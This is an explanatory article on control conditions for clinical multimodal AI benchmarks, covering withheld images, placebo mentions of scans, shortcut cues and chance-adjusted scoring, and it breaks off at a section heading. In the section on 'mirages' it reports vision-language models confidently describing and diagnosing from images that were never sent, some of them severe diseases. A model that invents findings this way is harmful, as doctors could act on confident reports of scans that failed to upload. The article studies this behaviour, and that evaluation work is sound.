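# Control conditions for clinical multimodal AI benchmarks: withheld, placebo and substituted inputs

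## What a clinical multimodal benchmark measures, and why it needs controls

A clinical multimodal benchmark is a fixed set of medical questions that combine text with at least one image and have known correct answers. Researchers use them to score vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text. Each kind of input, such as the written record, a radiograph or an MRI scan, is called a modality. The usual score is accuracy, the share of questions that the model answers correctly.

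Accuracy depends only on which answers the model gave, so it can't show which part of the input led to them. To find out, researchers add control conditions, which are versions of the test that differ from the original in one chosen respect. They can then attribute a change in score to that difference.

### One question and what its score seems to show

A typical item in *MedXpertQA* (Zuo, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes a 30-year-old man who has had worsening fatigue and shortness of breath for several months. A year earlier he travelled to South America. He has a heart murmur and crackles in both lungs. The item includes an image of his heart biopsy and asks for the most probable cause from five options: autoimmune granulomatous disease, or a viral, bacterial, fungal or parasitic infection.

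The multimodal part of MedXpertQA holds 2,000 questions with 2,852 images. Its sources include medical licensing and specialty examinations and the Image Challenge, a weekly quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. *OctoMed* (2025) uses 947 of the quiz's questions as a separate benchmark. Questions in both sets have five options, so blind guessing scores 20%. Zuo and colleagues present a score well above that as a measure of expert-level medical knowledge and reasoning. Readers often also take high accuracy as evidence that a model uses the image. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) tests that inference.

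That further step is doubtful for the biopsy item. The text mentions the trip to South America, and Chagas disease, a parasitic infection common in parts of Latin America, is a well-known cause of heart failure. A model that has learned this link can choose "parasitic infection" without the image.

### Three routes to the same answer

An invented case helps distinguish the possible routes. A tall, thin man of 22 comes to an emergency department with sudden pain on the right side of his chest. The item includes a chest radiograph, and the model must choose the diagnosis from five options. The incorrect options are "pneumonia", "pericarditis", "rib fracture" and "pulmonary embolism". The correct one is "right-sided pneumothorax with partial collapse of the upper lobe". A pneumothorax is air between the lung and the chest wall.

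A model can reach the correct answer, spontaneous pneumothorax, in three ways. It can detect the thin line on the radiograph that marks the edge of the collapsed lung, which is the evidence the question's author had in mind. It can rely on the case history, because sudden one-sided chest pain in a tall, thin young man is the textbook description of the condition. Or it can choose the option that is far longer and more specific than the rest, a flaw that researchers on multiple-choice examinations have warned about for decades, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *MedQA-MM*. All three earn the same point. Such shortcuts also exist outside invented examples. Across six medical datasets, Wang and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 62.6% with the full input and 54.0% without the image.

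Sometimes the text alone is enough to give the right answer. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Open-Source Vision-Language Models on Diverse Medical Imaging Tasks* (2025) includes a jaundice dataset that pairs photographs of newborns with their bilirubin level, the laboratory value doctors use to assess jaundice. Adding this value to the photograph significantly raised the accuracy of every model but one. The gain need not come from combining modalities, because a bilirubin cutoff of 12.9 mg/dL separates the two classes perfectly. Qwen2.5 reached almost 100% accuracy from the number alone, and three of the models did better with the number alone than with both.

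The bilirubin value is a shortcut if the test is about reading photographs. A shortcut is a signal that lets a model pick the right answer without the evidence that the question is supposed to test. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts more broadly, as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. In their toy example, a network is trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars in the training pictures were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network learned the positions. It did well on new pictures with the same layout, so that test could not distinguish a rule about position from the intended rule about shape. When the positions no longer matched, its accuracy fell to chance.

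### A cue is a shortcut only relative to a question

Doctors treat many pneumothoraces with a chest drain, a tube that is easy to see on a radiograph. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a classifier on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest radiographs. In the test set, 80% of the images with a pneumothorax also showed a drain. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC, or AUROC) is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The classifier's AUC was 0.94 for pneumothoraces with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Its overall AUC of 0.87 hid this weaker performance on untreated cases, which can be life-threatening and, unlike those with a drain, still need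 to be diagnosed.

*Slicing Through Bias* (2024) also found this dependence. Pneumothorax classifiers gave higher probabilities to images with a drain, whether or not the label was positive. The labels are also a problem, because ChestX-ray14 marks some images taken after treatment as positive. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) therefore repeats its main result on a dataset in which a radiologist outlined every pneumothorax.

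Yet the same tube can be what a question is about. Kim, Nam and colleagues (2024), in *Detection and position evaluation of chest percutaneous drainage catheter on chest radiographs*, built a system to find the drain and judge whether its tip is in the right place, using 1,217 radiographs, 280 of them with a badly placed drain. A model that ignored the tube would fail at this task. Wang and colleagues therefore define shortcuts item by item. The case history needs the same treatment. The young man's age and build are legitimate evidence if a benchmark tests diagnosis from the whole record, but they become a shortcut when someone reads the score as a measure of how well the model interprets radiographs.

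### The logic of a control

In a placebo-controlled drug trial, one group takes the drug and the other takes an identical pill without the active ingredient. Both groups see a doctor, swallow a pill and expect to improve, so the difference in their recovery estimates the effect of the ingredient. In a benchmark control, the researcher similarly runs one model twice on the same questions, changing only one thing between runs. The difference in score estimates the effect of that change. Unlike most trial patients, who are in only one group, a model can answer the same question under both conditions, so differences between patients don't affect the comparison.

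Changing only one thing in an experiment is hard. Geirhos and colleagues recount an experiment in which rats seemed to learn their way through a maze by subtle differences in the colour of its walls, although rats have poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint, whose odour differed by colour. When the experimenters controlled for smell, the apparent colour discrimination disappeared.

The apparent benefit of combining modalities also depends on which single-source models are in the comparison. *Clinical value claims in multimodal AI outpace supporting evidence* (Feng, 2026) audited 177 studies of clinical prediction models that combine data sources. In 78 of these studies, which had built a separate model for every source, the combined model beat the best single-source model by an average of 0.046 in AUROC. Leaving the strongest single-source model out of the comparison would have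 more than doubled the average gain, to 0.108. Full comparisons are also becoming less common. In an earlier review, 69.1% of studies made one, compared with an estimated 46.0% of studies from 2025 and 2026.

### Mention, presence and content

Adding a scan to a prompt changes several things together. The text now mentions a scan, the input contains an image, and that image carries information about this particular patient. Any of these could shift the answers. Four conditions separate them: the case text alone; the text plus a statement that a scan is available, with no image; the text and the statement plus an unrelated picture; and the text and the statement plus the patient's own scan. If S stands for the score in each condition, then

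S(own scan) − S(text) = [S(mention) − S(text)] + [S(unrelated picture) − S(mention)] + [S(own scan) − S(unrelated picture)]

The brackets on the right are the mention effect, the presence effect and the content effect, in that order. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model scores 50% on the text alone, 60% once the prompt mentions a scan, 61% with an unrelated picture and 64% with the real scan. A study that reported only the first and last scores would suggest that the scan was useful, although 10 of the 14 points gained came from mentioning it. In *Prompts Without Evidence*, Vu and Balloccu (2026) tested very similar conditions with brain MRI. A test mentioned in this way acts as a placebo modality, which is a plausible medical test whose results are either missing from the prompt or have no established diagnostic value for the task.

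The equation always holds, but its terms need careful interpretation. The presence effect here is the effect of adding a picture to a prompt that already mentions a scan, and it might differ for a prompt that does not. An unrelated picture may also confuse a model or make it refuse to answer, which lowers the score in that condition and makes the content effect look larger. The content effect includes everything specific to the patient's scan, such as a visible drain as well as the edge of a collapsed lung. A large content effect is therefore evidence that the model used the scan, but not that it used the finding.

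### Accuracy, balanced accuracy and F1

A small example shows a weakness of accuracy as a measure for yes-or-no questions. Suppose a benchmark asks "Is there a pneumothorax?" about 100 radiographs, and the correct answer is yes for 40 and no for 60. The table compares an invented model with always answering yes and always answering no.

| | Correct yes | Missed | False alarm | Correct no | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy | F1 |
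|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 30 | 10 | 12 | 48 | 78% | 75% | 80% | 77.5% | 73% |
| Always yes | 40 | 0 | 60 | 0 | 40% | 100% | 0% | 50% | 57% |
| Always no | 0 | 40 | 0 | 60 | 60% | 0% | 100% | 50% | 0% |

Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of patients with the condition whom the model correctly identifies as having it, here 30 of 40. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the model correctly identifies as not having it, here 48 of 60. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the two, and a model that always gives the same answer scores 50% on it, however common the condition is. Precision is the share of yes answers that are right, here 30 of 42. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It equals twice the number of correct yes answers, divided by the sum of that doubled number, the misses and the false alarms, which here is 60/82,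 or 73%.

A model that always answers no scores 60% on plain accuracy, which could be mistaken for modest skill. On questions about whether a finding was present, Lotfinia and colleagues measured an accuracy of 59.7% for LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical vision-language model that answered yes every time. Its balanced accuracy was 50.0%. F1 leaves out correct no answers, so a model that switches from always no to always yes gains 57 points of F1 in the table without learning anything about any patient.

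### Where these controls come from

Partial-input baselines, which test a model with part of the input missing, are older than medical vision-language models. They were used in visual question answering, where a model answers questions about photographs. *Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models* (Agrawal, Batra and Parikh, 2016) examined 263 questions that each occurred with at least 25 images. For 56% of these questions, one model gave the same answer for at least half of the images. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) pointed to a cause in the data. People had written the questions while looking at the photographs, and they asked about a clock tower only when there was one. Answering yes to every question that began "Do you see a" scored 87%. Goyal and colleagues searched for a second, similar photograph for which the same question had a different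 answer, so that a model without the image must get one of the pair wrong. Evening out the answers across the whole dataset would not have helped, because a model could still learn the usual answer to each type of question. On the new test set, the accuracy of a question-only model fell from 48.2% to 41.4%, and that of the best model with images fell from 60.4% to 54.2%.

Text-only tasks had the same problem. Natural language inference asks whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. On SNLI, a dataset with three answer classes, it was right 67.0% of the time, against 34.3% for always choosing the most common class. The crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses had favored certain words for certain classes,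 such as "nobody" in contradictions. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets to Improve Cross-dataset Generalization* (2019) reports that Poliak and colleagues found hypothesis-only models that beat always choosing the most common class on six of ten such datasets. Deleting the easy items does not reliably fix the problem, because, as Gururangan and colleagues observed, removing every contradiction that contains "no" makes the word a clue to the other two classes.

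The radiographs given to classifiers often contained clues to the diagnosis other than signs of disease. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, combined images from two hospital systems with pneumonia rates of 34.2% and 1.2%. Ranking the images by hospital alone predicted pneumonia with an AUC of 0.861, and a network could identify the hospital from the image more than 99.9% of the time. *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018) identified one clue as the metal token that marks left or right on a radiograph, which often differed by site. A pneumonia model trained on both systems reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those systems and 0.815 on images from a third.

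DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, tested such a marker by swapping the left-right markers of a COVID-19-positive and a negative image. The predicted odds of COVID-19 moved with the marker. As a control, they swapped random patches of the same size, which changed the output significantly less, so cutting and pasting alone did not explain the effect. Their classifiers lost half of their predictive performance on images from other hospitals. But DeGrave and colleagues warned against relying on new hospitals to expose shortcuts. Networks could also recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at the new sites, so a shortcut based on either would still work there.

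## Asking the question with the image withheld

The most direct control is to withhold the image and ask the same question again. If accuracy falls to the level of guessing, the model could not answer from the text alone. If accuracy hardly changes, the original score is weak evidence that the model can read images. Most published results fall between these two cases. To interpret them, a reader needs to know how the researchers withheld the image, what they told the model, and how accurate guessing would have been.

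### Three forms of the control

Most researchers test a model with and without the image and compare its scores. Some delete the image from the prompt. Others replace it with a blank picture, as in *OpenMedReason* (2026), a medical benchmark that also grades the model's reasoning. A blank picture preserves the prompt's format, but it may indicate to the model that something is missing.

A text-only control can also be a separate model that cannot accept images. Lotfinia and colleagues gave their questions to MedGemma-27B-text, a medical language model, which scored 55.3%. Answering no every time would have scored 52.0%. Three multimodal systems scored higher than the text-only model, at 68.8%, 65.0% and 58.2%. A system with access to the images ought to exceed the text-only score, but this comparison can't isolate the effect of the images because the models also differ in size and training.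 MedGemma-1.5-4B, which scored 58.2%, is much smaller than the text-only model. If it also encodes less medical knowledge, its 2.9-point lead understates how much the images raised its score.

The most demanding form of this control is to train a text-only model on the benchmark's questions and answers, then test it on held-out questions. Training lets the model learn patterns in the wording that a model not trained on the benchmark would miss, much as Gururangan and colleagues' classifier learned to label sentence pairs from the hypothesis alone.

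### How far accuracy falls

In September 2025, researchers at Microsoft reported tests of AI models on 1,141 questions from the medical journal *JAMA* and 743 from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) with the images removed. They repeated the test on 175 NEJM questions that clinicians had judged to need the image, where guessing would score 20%. The table gives the accuracy of five models.

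| Model | JAMA, with image | JAMA, without | NEJM, with image | NEJM, without | 175 questions, with image | 175 questions, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.6% | 82.9% | 80.9% | 67.6% | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.8% | 74.9% | 80.0% | 65.0% | 67.4% | 37.1% |
| o3 | 84.8% | 82.7% | 80.9% | 67.0% | 61.7% | 37.7% |
| o4-mini | 80.5% | 78.4% | 75.9% | 66.5% | 58.9% | 33.7% |
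| GPT-4o | 69.9% | 68.9% | 66.9% | 37.3% | 46.3% | 3.4% |

GPT-5 lost less than 4 points on the JAMA questions without the images. Clinicians who rated the benchmark considered it mostly solvable from the text, so a small loss is expected from a model with good medical knowledge. A JAMA score of 87% is therefore evidence of clinical reasoning from a written case, but little evidence of image reading. GPT-5 lost 13 points on the NEJM questions, which depend more on the images.

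GPT-5's score on the 175 selected questions is harder to explain. Without the image, it answered 66 correctly, where guessing would average 35. The standard deviation for guessing on a test of this size is about five questions, so luck can't account for the gap. If GPT-5 could answer some questions reliably without the image and guessed the rest, it would have to answer about 22% reliably to reach this score.

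GPT-4o scored far below chance on the same questions because it usually refused to answer. Refusals may also explain much of its 30-point fall on the full NEJM set. When researchers score non-answers as wrong, a large fall can therefore reflect refusals as well as use of the image.

More recent models show the same wide variation between benchmarks. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, ran five models, among them GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on ten sets of questions with and without the images. Five of the sets are medical or biomedical:

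| Question set | Without image | With image | Share of image-free runs in which the model declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD (chest radiographs) | 31% | 67% | 36% |
| PathVQA (pathology) | 28% | 46% | 37% |
| ReXVQA (chest radiographs) | 61% | 74% | 13% |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 57% | 60% | 0% |
| MedXpertQA, multimodal part | 41% | 43% | 3% |

The figures are averages over the five models. On DocVQA, a set of questions about scanned documents, accuracy was 12% without the image and 89% with it, because details such as the total on an invoice can't be guessed. The medical averages need some caution. Ahmed and colleagues limited most answers to 128 tokens, roughly a hundred words, which left little room for reasoning. GPT-5.5 returned nothing for 79% of the questions without an image and 38% of those with one. The accuracy figures cover only questions with an answer in both runs, which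 left 805 questions for GPT-5.5.

OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna, the newest model in this group of tests, scored 88.4% on the non-medical benchmark *HumanVQA* (2026) with the images and 54.3% without them. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, scored almost the same, 88.3% and 54.2%, so on that benchmark the newer model was no better at answering questions without the images.

In *OpenMedReason*, accuracy fell by roughly 25% for each of five models when a blank picture replaced the image. The grade for the models' written reasoning fell further, by 30% to 51%, though the medical knowledge part of that grade fell least. So some answers stayed correct even though the reasoning behind them no longer fitted the case.

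### The share of accuracy that remains

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) summarizes such results as the ratio of a model's accuracy without images to its accuracy with them. Across six benchmarks, three of them medical, the ratio averaged 70% to 80% for the four models tested (Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and two generations of Gemini Pro). Averages per benchmark ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical benchmarks at the upper end. Asadi and colleagues attribute this partly to the nature of medicine, where knowing how common each condition is already helps a great deal.

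The ratio counts lucky guesses as retained accuracy. Suppose a model scores 80% on yes-or-no questions with the images and 50% without them. It keeps 50/80, or 62.5%, of its accuracy, even though random guessing would also score 50%. A weaker model that scores 60% with the images and 50% without them keeps 83%. The ratio would make the weaker model look far more dependent on text, although both models are only guessing without the images.

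This matters for one of the three medical benchmarks, because the version of VQA-RAD that Asadi and colleagues used consists of 430 yes-or-no questions. It also weakens their finding that, in every pairing of model and benchmark, accuracy without images was larger than the gain from adding them. Guessing scores 50% on balanced yes-or-no questions, and images can add at most the remaining 50 points, so the finding would hold there even for a model that got no useful information from the text.

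Subtracting the chance level from both scores before dividing removes this problem. If c is the chance level,

share retained above chance = (accuracy without image − c) / (accuracy with image − c)

The model that scored 80% with images and 50% without them on yes-or-no questions now retains 0%. Asadi and colleagues also report how many questions three of the models answered correctly without images, as part of a procedure for filtering out those questions. These counts are enough to calculate both ratios for MedXpertQA, where chance is 20%.

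| Model | With image | Without image | Simple ratio | Share retained above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 75% | 64% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 31% |

Gemini-3-Pro scored highest with images and lowest without them. The images added 39.9 points to its score, more than the 37.9% it reached without them. On MicroVQA, its score calculated from the counts was 32.1% without images, and the images added 36.7 points. Both results contradict the statement about every pairing of model and benchmark, unless the filtering used separate runs with different scores. It is also uncertain whether Gemini-3-Pro read the images better than the other models did, since it may have declined to answer more often when they were missing.

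The MedXpertQA figures in the table differ from those of Ahmed and colleagues mainly in accuracy with images. Without images, Ahmed and colleagues' models averaged 41%, and the three models in the table scored between 38% and 49%. With images, Ahmed and colleagues' models averaged 43%, while the three in the table, which had room for extended reasoning, scored between 66% and 78%. A gain of only a point or so therefore can't be a fixed property of MedXpertQA, since the same questions can yield a gain of 40 points with a different model and different settings. A small gain is evidence about a particular run and doesn't show that the images are redundant.

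### Descriptions of images that nobody sent

Multiple-choice scores do not show how a model treats a missing image. To find out, Asadi and colleagues wrote Phantom-0, a set of 200 open-ended questions in 20 categories about images they never attached. One question is "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" They call it a mirage when a model answers such a question as if it had seen the image, without expressing any doubt.

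With the image withheld, all the models tested, including versions of GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, described an image anyway more than 60% of the time on average. Asked to interpret a chest radiograph, GPT-5 wrote a structured report with normal findings. Gemini-3-Pro diagnosed a stroke from a nonexistent brain MRI scan and named the artery involved. Asked to identify the tissue on a missing microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. Telling the models to base their statements on the visual evidence, a common instruction in benchmark prompts, raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for most of them.

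The invented findings lean towards disease. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini-3-Pro for a diagnosis from a skin picture, electrocardiogram, brain MRI, chest radiograph or pathology image, 200 times for each type. Every prompt listed one attachment, but no image was supplied. "Normal" was among the most common results, but diagnoses of disease were more common in total. They included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. Ahmed and colleagues suggest this happens because images enter training collections when they show something noteworthy, so the picture that best fits a medical question is usually abnormal.

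The 60% figure depends on an automated judge. GPT-5 read each response and decided whether it mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty, and every response it did not flag counted as a mirage. Ahmed and colleagues gave the same instructions to a smaller model, GPT-4o mini, and compared its judgments with those of a second judge that had a description of the picture each model had received. GPT-4o mini made some clear errors. The second judge found that 136 responses to blank pictures acknowledged the problem, but GPT-4o mini counted 33 of them as mirages. GPT-5 may be a better judge, but the rates are best read as approximate.

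Phantom-0 has no condition with images, so a high rate on it does not mean that a model ignores the images it receives. A high rate matters in practice because a doctor may get a confident report instead of an error message when a scan fails to upload. The same behavior leads many models to answer benchmark questions when the image is withheld, which is why they score so high in those controls.

### Omitting the image silently or announcing its absence

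The wording of the prompt changes the result of this control. Asadi and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 without images on MicroVQA, MedXpertQA and the general academic benchmark MMMU-Pro, using two prompts. The first was the normal prompt, which did not mention that the image was missing. The second added that the image had been removed and told the model to take its best guess. Accuracy was lower on all three benchmarks with the second prompt. On MMMU-Pro, the normal prompt gave higher accuracy in 23 of 30 subjects, lower accuracy in five and equal accuracy in two.

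Asadi and colleagues infer that the model works in two modes. When told to guess, it reasons cautiously from what the question states. When it behaves as though an image were present, it also draws on hidden patterns in the benchmark. That could be right, but the comparison does not test it directly. The added sentences told the model there was no image, gave it permission to guess, and asked for a written reason, and any of these might have lowered the score.

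The silent prompt was not neutral either, because for MedXpertQA it told the model to answer "based on the provided medical image" when there was none. Of the four conditions described earlier, this is the case text plus a mention of a scan, not the case text alone. A third run whose prompt doesn't mention an image would show whether the false mention raises the score or the accurate warning lowers it.

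The higher of the two scores is the better measure of how much a benchmark's text gives away. Every correct answer in either version came without the image, so the lower score only shows that one prompt produced fewer of the correct answers the text allows. Benchmark builders who screen questions by telling a model to guess, as MicroVQA did, are likely to miss some that a model can answer from text.

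### A text-only model trained on the benchmark

ReXVQA contains about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest radiographs from four US health systems. Asadi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a text-only language model with three billion parameters, on 100,000 of the benchmark's public training questions with the radiographs removed. On a held-out test set, it beat all the frontier multimodal models in the comparison and the average radiologist by more than 10%.

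Memorized test questions are unlikely to explain the model's score, because the developers released the language model about nine months before ReXVQA appeared and the organizers keep the held-out set private. But the model could learn from 100,000 ReXVQA examples which findings are usually present when a question asks about them, and how correct options differ in style from incorrect ones. The radiologists had not trained on these examples. Their lower score means that the benchmark rewards familiarity with patterns in its questions and answers, so the result is not a valid comparison of skill in reading radiographs.

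The result does not show that the multimodal models used these habits, since they scored lower than the model that had learned them. In tests by Ahmed and colleagues, five models scored an average of 13 points higher on ReXVQA when given the images. Some models can therefore benefit from the radiographs even when a benchmark is open to shortcuts.

Ahmed and colleagues give a formal account of why such shortcuts are attractive during training. Let A be the answer, Q the question and V the image. H stands for entropy, a measure of how uncertain the answer is given the information in brackets. The amount that the image adds to the question is

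I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

A standard training loss penalizes a model for giving low probability to the correct answer. Ahmed and colleagues prove that the lowest possible loss without the image is exactly I(A; V | Q) higher than the lowest possible loss with it. When the question nearly determines the answer, this quantity is close to zero, and training hardly favors a model that uses the image. The quantity depends on the set of questions as well as the disease, so the same radiographs could carry a lot of information about the answers to better-written questions.

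The accuracy of a trained text-only model is a practical lower bound on the accuracy possible without images. A low score is weaker evidence that the questions reveal little, because a larger model or one trained on more data might find patterns that this model missed.

### Where the remaining accuracy comes from

A model may score above chance without the image for at least three reasons. It may infer the diagnosis from the case history, as a doctor would. It may rely on answer priors, the tendency of certain answers to be correct for a given kind of question or set of options. Or its training data may have included the question and its answer.

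Legitimate inference requires a patient history, and one of the NEJM questions in the Microsoft tests has none. It reads "What is the diagnosis?" and lists carcinoid syndrome, dermatomyositis, endocarditis, lichen planus and porphyria. Without the image, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini all chose dermatomyositis, the correct answer, and chose it again after the researchers reordered the options. The question text gives no medical reason to prefer it. The models may have memorized the item, or they may have learned that dermatomyositis, with its distinctive rash, is a common subject of picture quizzes. Comparing accuracy on questions with and without a history, or deleting the history while keeping the options, would show how much of a benchmark's image-free score depends on legitimate inference.

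Simple rules are a first check on answer priors. García-Hidalgo (2026) tested models on 839 questions from Spain's entrance examinations for specialty training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. Always choosing the longest option would have scored 34.6%, while the best model configuration reached 94.8%. Such crude cues could have contributed little to the top scores. A trained text-only model is a stronger check because it can learn priors that nobody thought to look for.

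Memorization is harder to rule out on public benchmarks than on new or private questions. Asadi and colleagues found that just naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini-3-Pro's accuracy without images on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA. This suggests that the model had learned something about these datasets in training, which could equally be their general style or the individual questions.

The Spanish examinations come close to being one. They date from January 2026, and the models, GPT-5.2 and three versions of Claude 4.5, were all on the market by the end of 2025. García-Hidalgo compared questions that refer to an image with the rest. The odds of a correct answer on the image questions were 0.33 times those on other questions when the models received the images, and 0.11 times when they did not. If a model answered 95% of the other questions correctly, which is odds of 19 to 1, these odds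 ratios would correspond to about 86% correct on the image questions with the images and 68% without them. The models clearly did worse without the images, so they were getting some useful information from them. But they also did worse on the image questions than on the others when they received the images. Comparing image questions without their images only to text questions would have mixed that difference in difficulty with the effect of withholding the images.

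*An Automated, Contamination-Controlled VQA Benchmark for Evaluating Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) went further and removed both memory and history as explanations. Its 33,870 questions came from private radiology reports on 2,509 cancer patients at one institution. The models received the scan, the question and the options, but never the report. Three models then answered again with a blank picture in place of the scan. On questions that a language model had written from brain MRI reports, Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 81% in both conditions. GPT-5.2's score also changed little, and was about 74% with the blank picture.

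The models could not have memorized these questions, and they had no case history to reason from. They could draw only on general knowledge about such patients, all of whom had cancer, and on cues in the wording of the questions and options. A fixed template generated the other half of the benchmark from standard reporting schemes, and some of those questions have similarly skewed answers. About 92% of the brain MRI questions in that half are yes-or-no, and Liu and colleagues suggest that the models may have exploited how often each finding occurs.

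They also tested the claim that accuracy did not change. A difference that fails a significance test might just be too small for the test to detect, so they decided beforehand to treat differences within 5 points as negligible and tested whether the data showed each difference to be that small. Of 30 comparisons, 16 passed. Illegible scans can't fully explain the unchanged accuracy, even though each model saw 144 slices tiled into a single picture, with at most about 128 by 128 pixels per slice. MedGemma-27B, a medical model, lost 29 points on one set of liver CT questions when the same kind of picture was removed, so the tiled images held usable information.

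One of their results shows a limit of the control. On the template questions about lung CT, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56% with the scan and 73% with a blank picture, so the scans clearly affected its answers, even though they made them worse. A model's total score can also stay the same while the image corrects some answers and spoils others, which only a question-by-question comparison would detect.

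A model may give the same answer with and without an image, even if it uses the image when one is available. *Mirage Probes* (2026) labels individual responses by comparing the two answers, but treats the label as a proxy because the output alone does not reveal whether the model used the image. For example, a model may answer "pneumothorax" for a tall, thin young man with sudden chest pain without seeing his radiograph. Given the radiograph, it may give the same answer because it found the edge of the collapsed lung. To tell whether the model is relying on the text or the image, researchers need an image that points to a different answer from the one the text suggests.

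## Announcing a scan that is not supplied

Mentioning a scan can change a model's answers even when no scan is attached. Vu and Balloccu measured this effect with patient records, in the clearest test of a placebo modality. From the records alone, the small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B identified 8% of the patients who had depression. When the researchers added a false statement that MRI data were included, it identified 62%.

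### Why brain MRI suits the role

A placebo has to be plausible, and brain MRI is a plausible test for depression. Stolicyn, Harris and colleagues (2020) note in *Automated classification of depression from structural brain measures* that some studies report distinguishing depressed from healthy people with an accuracy of 80% or more. Most of those studies used fairly small samples and did not try to replicate the result in larger ones. A language model trained on such papers could easily have learned to associate brain scans with diagnoses of depression.

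Larger samples give much lower figures. In *A systematic evaluation of machine learning–based biomarkers for major depressive disorder* (2024), Winter, Blanke and colleagues looked for a signature of depression in 1,801 patients and healthy controls, and their best algorithm reached an accuracy of 62%. According to Vu and Balloccu, the search covered about four million models and included functional MRI, a genetic risk score and environmental risk factors as well as structural MRI, which shows the brain's anatomy. Structural MRI alone therefore did no better than 62%. *AI-based dimensional neuroimaging system for characterizing heterogeneity in brain structure and function* reports that the largest study of structural MRI, with 5,365 people, also reached at most 62%.

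An accuracy of 62% may still reflect a weak signal, so a real scan is not a perfect placebo. This matters when the researcher supplies a scan, but it doesn't affect the comparison of two prompts without one.

### The patients, the models and the prompts

Vu and Balloccu used two cohorts. They took 701 patients with active major depression and 1,071 healthy controls from FOR2107, a German study of depression and related disorders. Each person's text record covers factors such as age, education, stress, resilience, social support and life events, but omits the variables that would reveal the diagnosis. The second cohort, 487 people with cognitive decline and 849 without, came from OASIS-3, a dataset from an Alzheimer's research center at Washington University. Researchers have to apply for access to either dataset, so the records are unlikely to have been in the models' training data.

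The 12 vision-language models are open-weight (anyone can download them) and range from 2 to 72 billion parameters. Each had to choose between two categories, such as major depressive disorder and control, and then give a short explanation.

There were five main conditions. In the first, the prompt opens with a statement that the model is given clinical information about the patient, followed by the record. The second adds the words "and their MRI data (brain parcellation volume, visualization of brain regions)" to that statement. Parcellation divides a brain scan into regions so that software can measure each one. The prompt contains neither the measurements nor the picture. The third adds a plot of the patient's scan, and the fourth also adds the regional measurements as text. The fifth keeps the measurements but replaces the plot with a photograph of a dog or a science-fiction-style picture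 of a brain.

Vu and Balloccu ran two more prompts without an image on some models. One falsely announced that a functional MRI scan, which records brain activity, was supplied, and the other contained a remark about the weather. The table gives F1 scores on FOR2107 for the two models that gained most there from the MRI mention.

| Input | Qwen2.5-VL-3B, FOR2107 | Ministral-3-3B, FOR2107 | Qwen2.5-VL-3B, OASIS-3 | Ministral-3-3B, OASIS-3 |
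|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record only | 0.153 | 0.064 | 0.262 | 0.504 |
| Record, MRI mention | 0.728 | 0.480 | 0.589 | 0.541 |
| Record, MRI mention, scan plot | 0.680 | 0.723 | 0.501 | 0.592 |
| Record, MRI mention, scan plot, measurements | 0.723 | 0.677 | 0.595 | 0.563 |
| Record, MRI mention, unrelated picture, measurements | 0.728 | 0.675 | 0.619 | 0.568 |
| Record, false functional MRI mention | 0.702 | 0.361 | 0.379 | 0.569 |
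| Record, weather remark | 0.056 | 0.031 | 0.148 | 0.425 |

On FOR2107, Qwen2.5-VL-3B gained 0.575 from the mention of a scan alone, and adding the real scan lowered its score slightly. Anyone comparing only the first and fourth rows would have attributed a gain of 0.570 to the scan and its measurements. Announcing functional MRI raised the score almost as much as announcing structural MRI.

Ministral-3-3B gained 0.416 from the MRI mention and another 0.243 from the scan plot. The picture's content seems to have mattered little, since with the measurements also supplied, the model scored 0.677 with the scan and 0.675 with an unrelated picture. The effect of having any picture at all is harder to isolate because no condition combined the unrelated picture with the MRI mention but without the measurements, so the step from the second row to the fifth adds both the picture and the measurements.

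### Better evidence or a lower cut-off

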